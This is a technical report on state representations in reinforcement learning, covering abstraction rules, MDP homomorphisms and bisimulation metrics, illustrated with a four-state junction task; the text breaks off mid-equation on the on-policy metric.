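# Value-relevant state representations in reinforcement learning: generalisation, guarantees and evidence

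## States, observations and what generalising means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation. An agent that uses a camera receives thousands of pixel values, most of which may have little to do with its task. The agent therefore usually has an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short vector, and bases its decisions on that vector. "Representation" refers to both the network and the vector.

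A value-relevant representation keeps the information that bears on future reward and drops the rest. Researchers want one because a short, clean vector should make good decisions quicker to learn and should help the agent cope with images unlike any it met in training. The second benefit is more disputed, partly because "coping" can mean several things.

### Policies, values and a small example

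The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not change the probabilities of what comes next. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

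The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards to come and a reward $k$ steps away counts only $\gamma^k$ as much as one now. Two value functions express this, as Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s, a_t = a\Big].$$

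$V^\pi$ is the expected return from a state, and $Q^\pi$ the expected return from a state after a given first action. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, which satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

A task with four states illustrates these quantities. Every action in state A leads to junction L, and every action in state B leads to junction R. Turning left at L gives a reward of 1, as does turning right at R. The wrong turn gives 0, and either turn ends the episode. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent also sees a lamp that shows red or blue at random at each step and has no effect on the task.

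At L, $Q^*$ is 1 for left and 0 for right, so $V^*(L) = 1$, and by the same reasoning $V^*(R) = 1$. State A gives no reward and leads to a state of value 1, so $V^*(A) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and $V^*(B)$ is also 0.9. The best policy therefore has an average discounted return of 0.9 from the start. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability at the junction has an average discounted return of 0.45.

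### From state to observation

In an MDP, the agent knows which state it is in. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a simplification, because in general the environment has a hidden state and the agent gets only an observation derived from it. For example, a single image does not show speed, so agents commonly stack the last few frames into one observation.

Much of the theory of value-relevant encoders uses a model that lies between these cases, the exogenous block Markov decision process. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. In their example, an agent walks on a path beside a pond. Its camera image depends on its position on the path, which matters, and also on ducks, ripples, swaying trees and changing light, which don't. These distractions have their own dynamics, unlike random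 speckle. A duck on the left of the image will still be near the left a moment later, so an encoder trained to predict the next image can improve its predictions by encoding the distractions too.

Formally, the hidden situation has two parts, a task-relevant state $s$ and exogenous noise $\xi$. They evolve separately, and only $s$ affects reward:

$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(\xi' \mid \xi), \qquad \text{reward} = R(s, a).$$

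Under the "block" assumption, each observation $x$ comes from exactly one pair $(s, \xi)$, so some function $\phi^*$ recovers $s$ from $x$. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) call this function the oracle encoder in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. The agent has no access to $\phi^*$ and has to learn a substitute from experience.

In the junction task, $s$ is the place (A, B, L or R) and $\xi$ is the lamp colour, which makes eight situations. With ten independent lamps instead of one, there would be $4 \times 2^{10} = 4096$ situations but still only four places. Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm that exploits this difference. When the task-relevant part is nearly deterministic, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows with the number of task-relevant states and does not depend directly on the number of noise states.

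*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that the model forbids any interaction between noise and the controllable state, which an earlier definition of exogenous noise allowed. Under this model, a duck that blocks the walker's path no longer counts as noise. Occlusion is a harder case. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which splits the state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, acknowledges that such a split handles background pixels but not objects that cover the task itself. If a duck fills the lens, two positions on the path give the same picture, and no encoder can recover the position from that picture alone.

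Definitions of $s$ are also somewhat loose. Efroni and colleagues describe it as what the agent can manipulate, and *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of control tasks with visual distractors, uses a similar definition. Yet its list of such variables for driving includes all the other vehicles, which the driver does not control. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this inconsistency by classifying variables both by whether the agent's actions change them and by whether they affect reward. Other cars and traffic lights are then uncontrollable but reward-relevant. A value-relevant encoder has to select variables by their relevance to reward. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) defines this relevance recursively, so that an element of the state is relevant if it influences the current reward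 or influences later elements that in turn influence reward. Place A gives no reward but is relevant because it determines which junction comes next.

### Four kinds of new situation

Papers in this area use "generalisation" and "robustness" for at least four different tests.

| Test | What changes | In the junction task |
|---|---|---|
| New noise of the same kind | Fresh draws from the noise met in training | The lamp is red or blue again |
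| New kinds of noise | The source of the noise, while the task stays fixed | The lamp turns green |
| New levels | The layout, and often the look as well | A new corridor ends in a junction the agent has never visited |
| New rewards | What the task pays for | Left pays under a red lamp, right under a blue one |

In Luo and colleagues' terms, the red and blue lamp is an in-distribution test and the green lamp is an out-of-distribution test. Both labels cover a wide range of difficulty. In their in-distribution tests, a background of random pixel noise changes at every step, but a background photograph stays the same from training to test, so an encoder that has merely fitted that photograph can pass. In their out-of-distribution tests, they replace the training videos with other videos. Zhang and colleagues required agents to generalise further, training them with coloured circles drifting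 behind a simulated robot and testing them with natural video in the background.

The standard test with new levels is Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate each level from a random seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual protocol, in which an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and is then evaluated on the full range of levels with no further learning. Ignoring the background is not enough here, because an unseen level can put the agent in a task-relevant state it has never met, and an encoder that removes the scenery does not tell it what to do there. A new reward can be worse still. If it makes the correct turn depend on the lamp's colour, that colour becomes task-relevant, and an agent whose encoder has dropped it can only guess.

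A method's results on one test of generalisation are weak evidence of its results on others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change between training and use: the starting states, how observations arise, the dynamics, the rewards, and how the policy's actions are carried out. In the benchmarks and small experiments it covers, the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, and no method ranked first for all of them.

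A common measure is the generalisation gap, the return in training conditions minus the return in test conditions. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only alongside the test return. In the junction task, for example, the coin-tossing agent has learned nothing, yet its gap is zero because it earns 0.45 under red, blue and green lamps alike.

### The argument for dropping the irrelevant

The case for value-relevant encoders mostly concerns new noise. It has three premises:

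1. Much of an observation has no bearing on reward, now or later.
2. An encoder that drops this part makes a new observation look like a familiar one.
3. A policy learned on the representation then carries over to the new observation.

Echchahed and Castro use driving as an example. A driving agent needs to represent the positions of vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, but not the colours of buildings or the species of trees. An agent that represents only what it needs should transfer more easily from the cities it trained in to others.

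If the lamp turns green, a colour that never occurred in training, the oracle encoder still maps the image of L to "L", as it did under red and blue. The policy receives the same input, turns left and collects 1, and the average return stays at 0.9.

Suppose instead that the encoder keeps the colour and outputs two numbers: $p$, which is $-1$ at L and $+1$ at R, and $c$, which is 0 for red and 1 for blue. Training has produced a policy that turns right whenever $p + 0.3c > 0$. The weight on $c$ is unnecessary, but it caused no mistakes in training, where the sum was $-1$ or $-0.7$ at L and $1$ or $1.3$ at R. If the encoder outputs $c = 5$ for green, the sum at L becomes $0.5$, so the agent turns right and earns nothing. It still turns correctly at R, so the average return falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

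How much of an observation is irrelevant varies by task. Zhang and colleagues hold that images from a real car are mostly irrelevant detail, but acknowledge that in popular simulated benchmarks almost any change in the image is likely to matter. An agent can safely be expected to act well on familiar representations as long as the dynamics and rewards don't change and training has covered the task-relevant state.

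An encoder that ignores the lamp's colour on every training image can still respond to a new colour. Suppose the training lamps are red or blue and the encoder outputs $p + 2(r + b - 1)$, where $p$ is $1$ at R and $-1$ at L, and $r$ and $b$ are the lamp's red and blue intensities. Under a red or blue lamp the bracket is zero, so the output is $p$. Under a green lamp the bracket is $-1$, so the output at R is $1 - 2 = -1$, which is the code for L, and the agent turns left. Luo and colleagues define perfect denoising as grouping all possible observations as the oracle encoder does, but they note that an agent has no reason to denoise observations outside its training distribution. Whether the encoder ignores green depends on the variety of lamps in training and on how the network extrapolates, not on the definition of value relevance.

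This problem also occurs in trained networks. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simple platform game with a fixed look, froze its encoder, and then changed the background, the distractors or the agent's appearance while keeping the game situation the same. The representations moved, mainly along directions in which they had already varied during training. Only position and layout had varied in training, so the policy may well respond to a new background as if the position had changed. The result is fair evidence that reward alone does not produce invariance, but weaker evidence about encoders trained with varied noise, since this one saw only a single look.

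### The contrast with reconstruction

The main alternative trains the encoder together with a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the whole image from the vector. The training signal is the pixel error, which doesn't account for whether a pixel matters to the task. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose model is trained to give as much weight to the leaves on nearby trees as to the traffic lights.

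Suppose that in the junction task the images of L and R differ in 10 pixels, the lamp fills 100, each of these pixels is either 0 or 1, and the representation can store only one bit. If it stores the junction, the decoder's best guess for every lamp pixel is one half, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 25 in total. If it stores the lamp, the total error is only 2.5, so minimising reconstruction error favours storing the lamp. A policy that sees only the lamp cannot tell L from R, and the agent is back at 0.45. Real encoders have more room, so they usually keep both. In that case the harm is that a colour the policy should never have seen affects its decisions.

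Freed and colleagues identify another pressure to encode irrelevant detail in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of the environment and train inside it. Dreamer assumes that the current image depends on the past only through the current representation, so the representation has to carry anything in earlier frames that helps to predict the next background, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

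Reconstruction still has strengths. It needs no rewards, so it can use large amounts of unlabelled video and train the encoder before the agent has ever made a correct turn. It also keeps the lamp, which helps if the reward later comes to depend on it. Reconstruction works very well on clean images, and Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier agents without it did worse than Dreamer on the survival game Crafter, a deficit their own method removes. Reconstruction struggles mainly when the background is busy. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compared training signals and found that reconstruction kept pace with the others on plain backgrounds but made little progress once natural video played behind the robot.

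Removing the decoder does not by itself remove the lamp's colour from the representation, however. Freed and colleagues train their encoder so that its output suffices to predict the reward and its own next value, and they point out that an encoder that preserves the entire history also meets this requirement. In the junction task, the pair (place, colour) predicts reward as well as the place alone. Their method pushes the colour out by fixing the length of the output vector's mean and adding a little noise to it, which limits how much information the vector can carry.

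## Which differences between states a representation must keep

In the junction task, the agent performs just as well if the red and blue lamps are merged, but very badly if L and R are merged. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that specifies which states to merge by sorting them into groups. An agent that sees only the group has to behave the same way in every state in it. An encoder that gives two observations the same vector puts them in the same group.

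### Equal value is too weak a test

Since the aim is to keep what bears on future reward, one might merge any two states with the same $V^*$. In the junction task this puts L with R (both worth 1) and A with B (both worth 0.9). Suppose the agent turns left with probability $p$ at the merged junction. It collects $p$ on average at L and $1-p$ at R, and it is equally likely to be at either, so it earns

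$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is. Merging has cut the value at the junction from 1 to 0.5 and the average return from the start from 0.9 to 0.45, which is what coin-tossing earns. A network that reads the merged code could still predict $V^*$ without error, because $V^*$ is the value of acting well from here on and contains no trace of which action that is. It would be enough for an agent that could simulate each turn from its true place and compare the outcomes, but this agent no longer knows its true place.

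$Q^*$ has one value per action. Left and right are worth 1 and 0 at L, but 0 and 1 at R, so L and R have different $Q^*$ values. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value, so states with the same $Q^*$ for every action can be merged without affecting its choices. A and B can be merged by this test. Both actions are worth 0.9 in both states, because the agent reaches its junction whichever action it takes and sees which junction it is on arrival.

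### Five rules, from strict to loose

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the merging rules then in use into five types, ordered from finest to coarsest. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each type guarantees for planning on the merged states and for Q-learning, an algorithm that after every step moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate at the next state. The last column below gives the number of groups left after each type of rule merges the eight situations in the junction task (four places, two lamp colours).

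| States may merge if they have | Best policy on the groups is best in the original task | Q-learning on the groups | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same rewards and the same transitions between groups (bisimilar) | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy | 4 |
| equal $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ and action | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy | 4 |
| equal $Q^*$ for every action | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy | 3 |
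| the same best action, with the same value | Yes | May never settle, but its greedy choices are optimal | 3 |
| the same best action | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy | 2 |

Each rule implies the one below it. Bisimilar states have equal $Q$ under every policy that treats bisimilar states alike. These policies include an optimal one, so the states also have equal $Q^*$. States with equal $Q^*$ for every action have the same best action and the same value for it, and the bottom rule requires only the same best action.

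**Bisimilar states.** Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

*Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) proves that such merging is harmless with a short argument that works backwards from the last step of a task. At the end, merged states have the same value by assumption. If the value one step later depends only on the group, then for every action the reward plus the expected later value also depends only on the group, and so does the best action. The conditions for merging must hold for all actions, not only those the current policy tries.

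A and B fail this test because neither gives a reward, but they lead to different junctions, where different turns are rewarded. Distinguishing A from B is necessary for predicting what comes next, but not for acting well.

A representation that must preserve only **equal Q for every policy** can merge states whose rewards and transitions both differ. For example, one state might give a reward of 0.9 and end the episode, while another gives no reward but leads to a reward of 1 one step later, whatever the agent does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both are worth 0.9 under every policy, so the representation may merge them. Merging them loses the information about when the reward arrives.

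A representation that merges states with **equal $Q^*$** merges A and B. The agent still earns 0.9 on average, but it can no longer predict from the merged code which junction it will reach.

**Same best action and value.** At another junction, M, a left turn gives a reward of 1 and a right turn gives 0.5. M has the same best action and value as L, but a different $Q^*$ for the right turn. If a representation merges the two, the estimate for turning right is an average of 0 and 0.5, weighted by how often the agent visits each junction. The estimate keeps moving if the agent's behaviour keeps changing those weights, but Walsh and colleagues show that Q-learning does converge if the agent explores with a fixed policy. In either case the greedy choice is still to turn left, because any average of 0 and 0.5 is below 1.

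The loosest rule merges states that share a best action, even if their values differ. Suppose there is also a fork with two corridors. The first leads to L, where turning left gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 0.1 on entry and leads to a junction N, where turning left gives 0.2 and turning right gives nothing. Left is best at both junctions, so the rule merges them and the agent estimates a single value $v$ for both. At the fork it compares $0.9v$ with $0.1 + 0.9v$ and takes the second corridor, whatever $v$ is. Its return is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, whereas the first corridor would have given 0.9.

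An agent using the merged states could still follow the best policy, which is to take the first corridor and then turn left, but its value estimates were wrong. A method that compares the returns of whole policies could still find the best one, and Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may work where Q-learning fails.

### Why stricter rules generalise less

A stricter rule leaves more groups, and the agent has to learn about each one separately. This is a drawback of bisimilarity, which looks like the safe choice if we consider only these guarantees. Echchahed and Castro describe the dilemma that too much information in the representation slows learning, while too little makes the best policy unreachable.

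*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives the example of an endless corridor with a reward at its left end. $Q^*$ shrinks with distance from the reward, so no two positions share it and the equal-$Q^*$ rule merges nothing, even though the best action is "left" everywhere. An agent that keeps a separate code for each position and trains only near the reward learns nothing about positions further out. With the same training, an agent that uses one code for the whole corridor acts correctly there.

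They also bound the return an agent loses when test episodes start in different places from training episodes. The bound has one part that shrinks as the number of groups $n$ grows, because finer groups describe the task more accurately, and another that grows with $n$, because the agent will meet more groups at test time that it never met in training. If the agent trains for $T$ steps, and the visiting frequencies in training and test are independent random draws, the expected share of test visits to unknown groups is

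$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}.$$

For $T = 1000$, that is about 1% with 11 groups and 50% with 1001. The total is U-shaped in $n$. Independence is a crude assumption, since training and test usually resemble each other more than it implies. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Merging too many states also hurts performance. In a version of the children's game "hot and cold", an agent on an endless grid observes only whether its last move took it nearer the goal. Mustakim and Lehnert built policies using starting points within three steps of the goal, then tested them from further away. Policies that remembered only the last one or two steps chose many more wrong moves than policies that remembered four.

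The looser rules also have a practical problem. Bisimilarity needs only the rewards and transitions, but an agent has to know $Q^*$ before it can apply the looser rules, and by then it has solved the task. Walsh and colleagues get around this by solving a sample of small tasks, recording which state variables mattered in any of them, and ignoring the rest in new, larger tasks.

In their grid world, a state consists of a position ($X$ and $Y$), a colour and a counter, and the colour and the counter each take $d$ values. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The equal-$Q^*$ rule therefore has to keep colour, but the looser rule "same best action and value" keeps only the position. For $d = 100$, each position corresponds to 10,000 original states, 100 abstract states under equal $Q^*$ and one under the looser rule. The loosest rule keeps only $X$,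 and planning on $X$ alone gives a bad policy in the new tasks. The guarantees carry over to new tasks if the sample of solved tasks is large. If the sample is small, a variable that didn't matter in any of the sampled tasks may matter in the next one.

### Merging mirror images by swapping actions

All five rules compare left in one state with left in another. L and R are mirror images, and a person would describe both as "a junction with one correct turn". Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a framework that can use this, based on MDP homomorphisms. A homomorphism is a map $\sigma$ from states to abstract states together with a map $\alpha_s$ from actions to abstract actions, which may be different in each state $s$. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, require that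 translation leaves the reward unchanged, and that the chance of reaching an abstract state equals the total chance of reaching any of its members. If $z = \sigma(s)$ and $b = \alpha_s(a)$ are the translated state and action, this means that for every abstract state $y$

$$R(s,a) = \bar R(z,b), \qquad \sum_{s' :\, \sigma(s') = y} P(s' \mid s,a) = \bar P(y \mid z,b).$$

In the junction task, let $\sigma$ map L and R to one abstract junction J, and A and B to one abstract start. Let $\alpha_L$ map left to "correct" and right to "wrong", and let $\alpha_R$ do the reverse. At J, "correct" gives reward 1 and "wrong" gives 0, and every action at the start leads to J. This reduces the eight situations to two. The optimal values match those of the original task, $Q^*(s,a) = \bar Q^*(\sigma(s), \alpha_s(a))$, as *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026)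 sets out. The best abstract policy chooses "correct" at J, which translates back to left at L and right at R.

These are the same two groups that equal $V^*$ produced, but a homomorphism also translates the actions, and the translation depends on whether the agent is at L or R. The agent can therefore learn values and dynamics once for both states, provided that whatever turns "correct" into a movement still has access to the original state. If the encoder passes only J to the policy, the result is 0.5 again.

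*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) builds known symmetries into the network, so that a mirrored input produces a mirrored choice of action. For continuous control, *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) has the agent learn the homomorphism and the policy together.

Mazouz and colleagues estimate how much data a known symmetry saves. They use a standard upper bound on the number of poor episodes, which grows with the number of state-action pairs and the number of states that can follow a pair. So they apply the bound to the reduced task and divide by the number of symmetric copies of states, actions and successors. Multiplying these factors can overstate the saving. For example, there are four pairs of place and turn at the junctions, and the mirror symmetry reduces them to two. Dividing again because left and right are mirror images would merge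 the correct turn with the wrong one.

Some ordinary agents seem to learn such symmetries without help. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents on a maze with six successive two-way choices. One was DQN, which learns Q-values and acts on them. The other was PPO, which adjusts its policy directly and learns values as a side task. Their networks were identical except for the output layers, and both agents solved the maze. DQN's representations were similar for states that a homomorphism would merge, and PPO's were similar for states with the same best action. Overlap between the two groupings explains little of this, since only 5% of the state pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent under the homomorphism. Of all state pairs, 30% shared a best action and 2.4% were equivalent. A value-learning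 agent that gathered its data the way PPO does learned representations like DQN's, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference.

In this maze, however, states that the homomorphism groups together also have similar values, so DQN may simply have grouped states by value. DQN also cannot have merged equivalent states completely, because 38% of the equivalent pairs require different actions and DQN chose the correct ones.

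Halvagal and colleagues also transferred agents between three Atari games, with three runs per setting. Training on an earlier game usually helped DQN, but it usually had no effect on PPO or harmed it. DQN's one clear failure was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes. The researchers present the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation and leave the causal test, training PPO to respect the symmetry, to later work.

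### What else survives the merger

An agent may need its representation to predict more than the best action, such as whether a plan is safe or how two states compare. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, ask which properties carry over in general from states to groups of states. Their condition is that encoding a state and then taking a step in the abstract model gives the same result as taking the real step and then encoding the new state. Actions keep their names under this condition, so L and R stay apart.

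This condition provably holds exactly when the merged states are bisimilar. It is also equivalent to requiring that the representation predict the reward and the distribution of the representation at the next step, so training an encoder on those predictions can recover bisimilar groups without computing distances between states. The condition implies that the representation predicts the next observation, but the converse does not hold.

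Their main theorems cover any property with a one-step recursive definition. For example, a state is safe if its own observation is safe and every state that can follow it is safe. Value functions and bisimulation relations have the same form. When the encoder meets the condition, any such property that is consistent on the original states gives a consistent one on the groups. If every group contains at least one state, one can also check a property proposed for the groups by translating it back to the original states. A researcher who invents a new safety measure or notion of similarity of this form therefore doesn't need a new proof that it carries over to the groups.

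Grouping states by value gives no such guarantee. Two states can have equal values because a difference in immediate reward cancels a difference in what follows, as with the reward of 0.9 now and the reward of 1 a step later. Similarly, "the next correct turn is left" is true at A and false at B, so the agent can't tell whether it is true from a representation that merges A and B because their $Q^*$ values are equal. Which differences a representation must keep depends on whether the agent will use it only to choose actions or also to plan and check safety.

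Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, relax the condition in another direction. They give each group a fixed weighting of its members and require that, for every policy, averaging over the group and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then averaging. Members of a group may then have different values, and the group's value is their weighted average. They prove that optimal policies in the original task correspond to optimal policies on the groups, and vice versa, under a condition strictly weaker than a homomorphism's. But they compute each group's reward from a policy defined on the original states, so the method is more useful for reducing the computation needed to solve a known task than for deciding which differences between states an encoder can ignore.

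Zhang, Luo and Baltieri's results hold only for exact preservation, and they leave approximate versions and practical algorithms to later work. Requiring exactness is a serious restriction for an agent with a camera. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact rules merge no states when no two situations are quite alike. They propose merging nearly equivalent states instead and accepting a limited loss.

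## Measuring how differently two states behave

To merge nearly equivalent states, an agent needs a number for how far they are from equivalent, but two states are either bisimilar or not. Suppose the junction task had another junction, L′, where a left turn gives a reward of 0.99 instead of 1. Neither L′ nor R is bisimilar to L. An agent that treats L′ as L loses no reward, but one that treats R as L takes the wrong turn.

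Probabilities cause the same problem. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, originally from 2004) describes two states that can each lead to a third, the only one with a reward. The two are bisimilar if they have exactly the same chance of reaching it, but not if the chances differ even in the tenth decimal place, however small the reward. An agent has to estimate these chances from experience, so two bisimilar states can look different. If the true chance is 0.5 from both states and the agent makes 1,000 trials from each, it may well count 497 successes from one and 508 from the other.

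Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the test with a distance. They require it to be 0 between bisimilar states and to change smoothly when rewards and transition probabilities change. The second requirement rules out a distance that is 0 between bisimilar states and 1 between all others, which would add no information to the test. The result is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third state is never shorter) and may be 0 for two different states, as it should be for L under a red lamp and L under a blue one.

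### The bisimulation metric

For each action, the bisimulation metric adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted difference between the places where the action leads. It then takes the largest sum over all actions:

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big( |R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big) \Big).$$

Ferns and colleagues put adjustable weights on the two terms, for example $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, which keeps distances between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. Later papers mostly use 1 and $\gamma$, as this report does. Switching from the first pair of weights to the second multiplies every distance by the same factor.

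$W_1(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues explain as a transport problem. One probability distribution is a set of supplies, the other is a set of demands, and a plan specifies how much probability to move from each state $s$ to each state $s'$. Multiplying each amount moved by $d(s,s')$ and adding the results gives the plan's total, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total any plan can achieve. Suppose an action in one state leads to L with probability 0.7 and to R with probability 0.3, while in another state it leads to each with probability 0.5. The best plan moves 0.2 from L to R and leaves the rest in place, so the distance is $0.2 \times d(L,R)$. Any such plan is also called a coupling, which is a joint distribution over pairs of next states whose marginals are the two original distributions.

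The definition is circular, since $d$ appears on both sides. To compute $d$, one starts with a distance of 0 between all states, evaluates the right-hand side for every pair, substitutes the results for $d$ and repeats. In the junction task this takes two rounds.

| Pair of states | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A and L | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
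| L under a red lamp, L under a blue lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A under a red lamp, A under a blue lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, only rewards count, because all next states are still at distance 0. Left gives a reward of 1 at L and 0 at R, so the distance between L and R becomes 1. A and B give no reward, so the distance between them stays 0. In round 2, every action takes A to L and B to R, which are now 1 apart, so the distance between A and B becomes 0.9 after discounting. A and L differ most under left, which gives a reward of 1 at L and 0 at A. Left also takes A to L but ends the episode from L, which adds 0.9 and makes the distance 1.9. A third round changes nothing.

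A and L have nearly the same value, 0.9 and 1, but the distance between them is 1.9. The distance is always at least as large as the difference in $V^*$, and it can be much larger.

Repeating the update always leads to the same distance, because each round shrinks the difference between any two candidates. If two candidate distances differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair of states, then in the next round their reward terms are identical and their transport terms differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because the distance each unit of probability moves differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The discount reduces this to $\gamma\varepsilon$, and taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge it. After $n$ rounds the candidates differ by at most $\gamma^n\varepsilon$, so only one distance satisfies the equation, and every starting point converges to it.

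This is the argument of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) apply to the metric in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*. Ferns and colleagues originally argued from order instead, showing that distances starting at zero never decrease and approach the smallest solution from below. With weights $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 44 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.01. Ferns and the same two colleagues extended the definition to infinite state spaces, including continuous ones, in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012). An agent that reads positions or speeds as real numbers needs that extension.

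### Why the metric ignores exogenous noise

The zero distances in the lamp example generalise. Luo and colleagues prove that in an exogenous block MDP, two observations with the same task-relevant state are at distance 0, whatever their noise. Their proof goes through the computation round by round.

All distances are 0 at the start, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after $n$ rounds, and take two observations that share the task-relevant state $s$ but have noise $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. For any action, their rewards are equal, because reward depends only on $s$ and the action. The transition term is the smallest expected distance over all couplings of the next observations, so it is enough to find one coupling with expected distance 0. We can build one by drawing a single next state $s'$ from $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for both observations, then drawing their next noise separately from $P(\cdot \mid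 \xi_1)$ and $P(\cdot \mid \xi_2)$. This coupling is valid because each next observation has the correct distribution. Every pair it produces shares $s'$, so its distance is 0 by assumption. Distances cannot be negative, so the transition term is 0 for every action, and the claim holds after $n+1$ rounds and in the limit.

The coupling is valid only because the noise evolves by itself. If the duck could block the walker's path, the next position would depend on the duck, and the two sides could not share one draw of $s'$.

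Perfect denoising, as Luo and colleagues define it, also requires that observations with different task-relevant states stay apart, which the proof does not cover. If two states on the designer's list of task-relevant states were bisimilar, the metric would put them at distance 0 as well. This would not harm the agent's decisions, but the metric would recover the designer's list with those states merged.

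### Following one policy

Taking the worst case over all actions makes the metric pessimistic. If two junctions are identical except that one has a trapdoor, and jumping in gives a reward of −100, the distance between them is at least 100, even if no sensible agent would ever jump. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example that involves no danger or bad luck. Two states are each worth $10K$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, one through action $a$ and the other through action $b$, yet the distance between them is also $10K$, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large. The same happens with L and R on a smaller scale.

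A variant called lax bisimulation removes part of the problem by matching actions across states, as a homomorphism does. It pairs left at L with right at R, so the distance between the two junctions is 0. Castro notes that it still counts actions that no good policy takes. The maximum is also hard to compute for a robot whose joints accept a continuous range of forces.

Castro's alternative is the on-policy bisimulation metric, which compares only what happens under one given policy $\pi$. Let $R^\pi(s)$ be the expected reward and $P^\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ the distribution of next states when $\pi$ chooses the action. Then

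$$d_\pi(s_1,s_2) = |R^\pi(s_1) - R^\pi(s_2)| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_1),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_2)\big).$$

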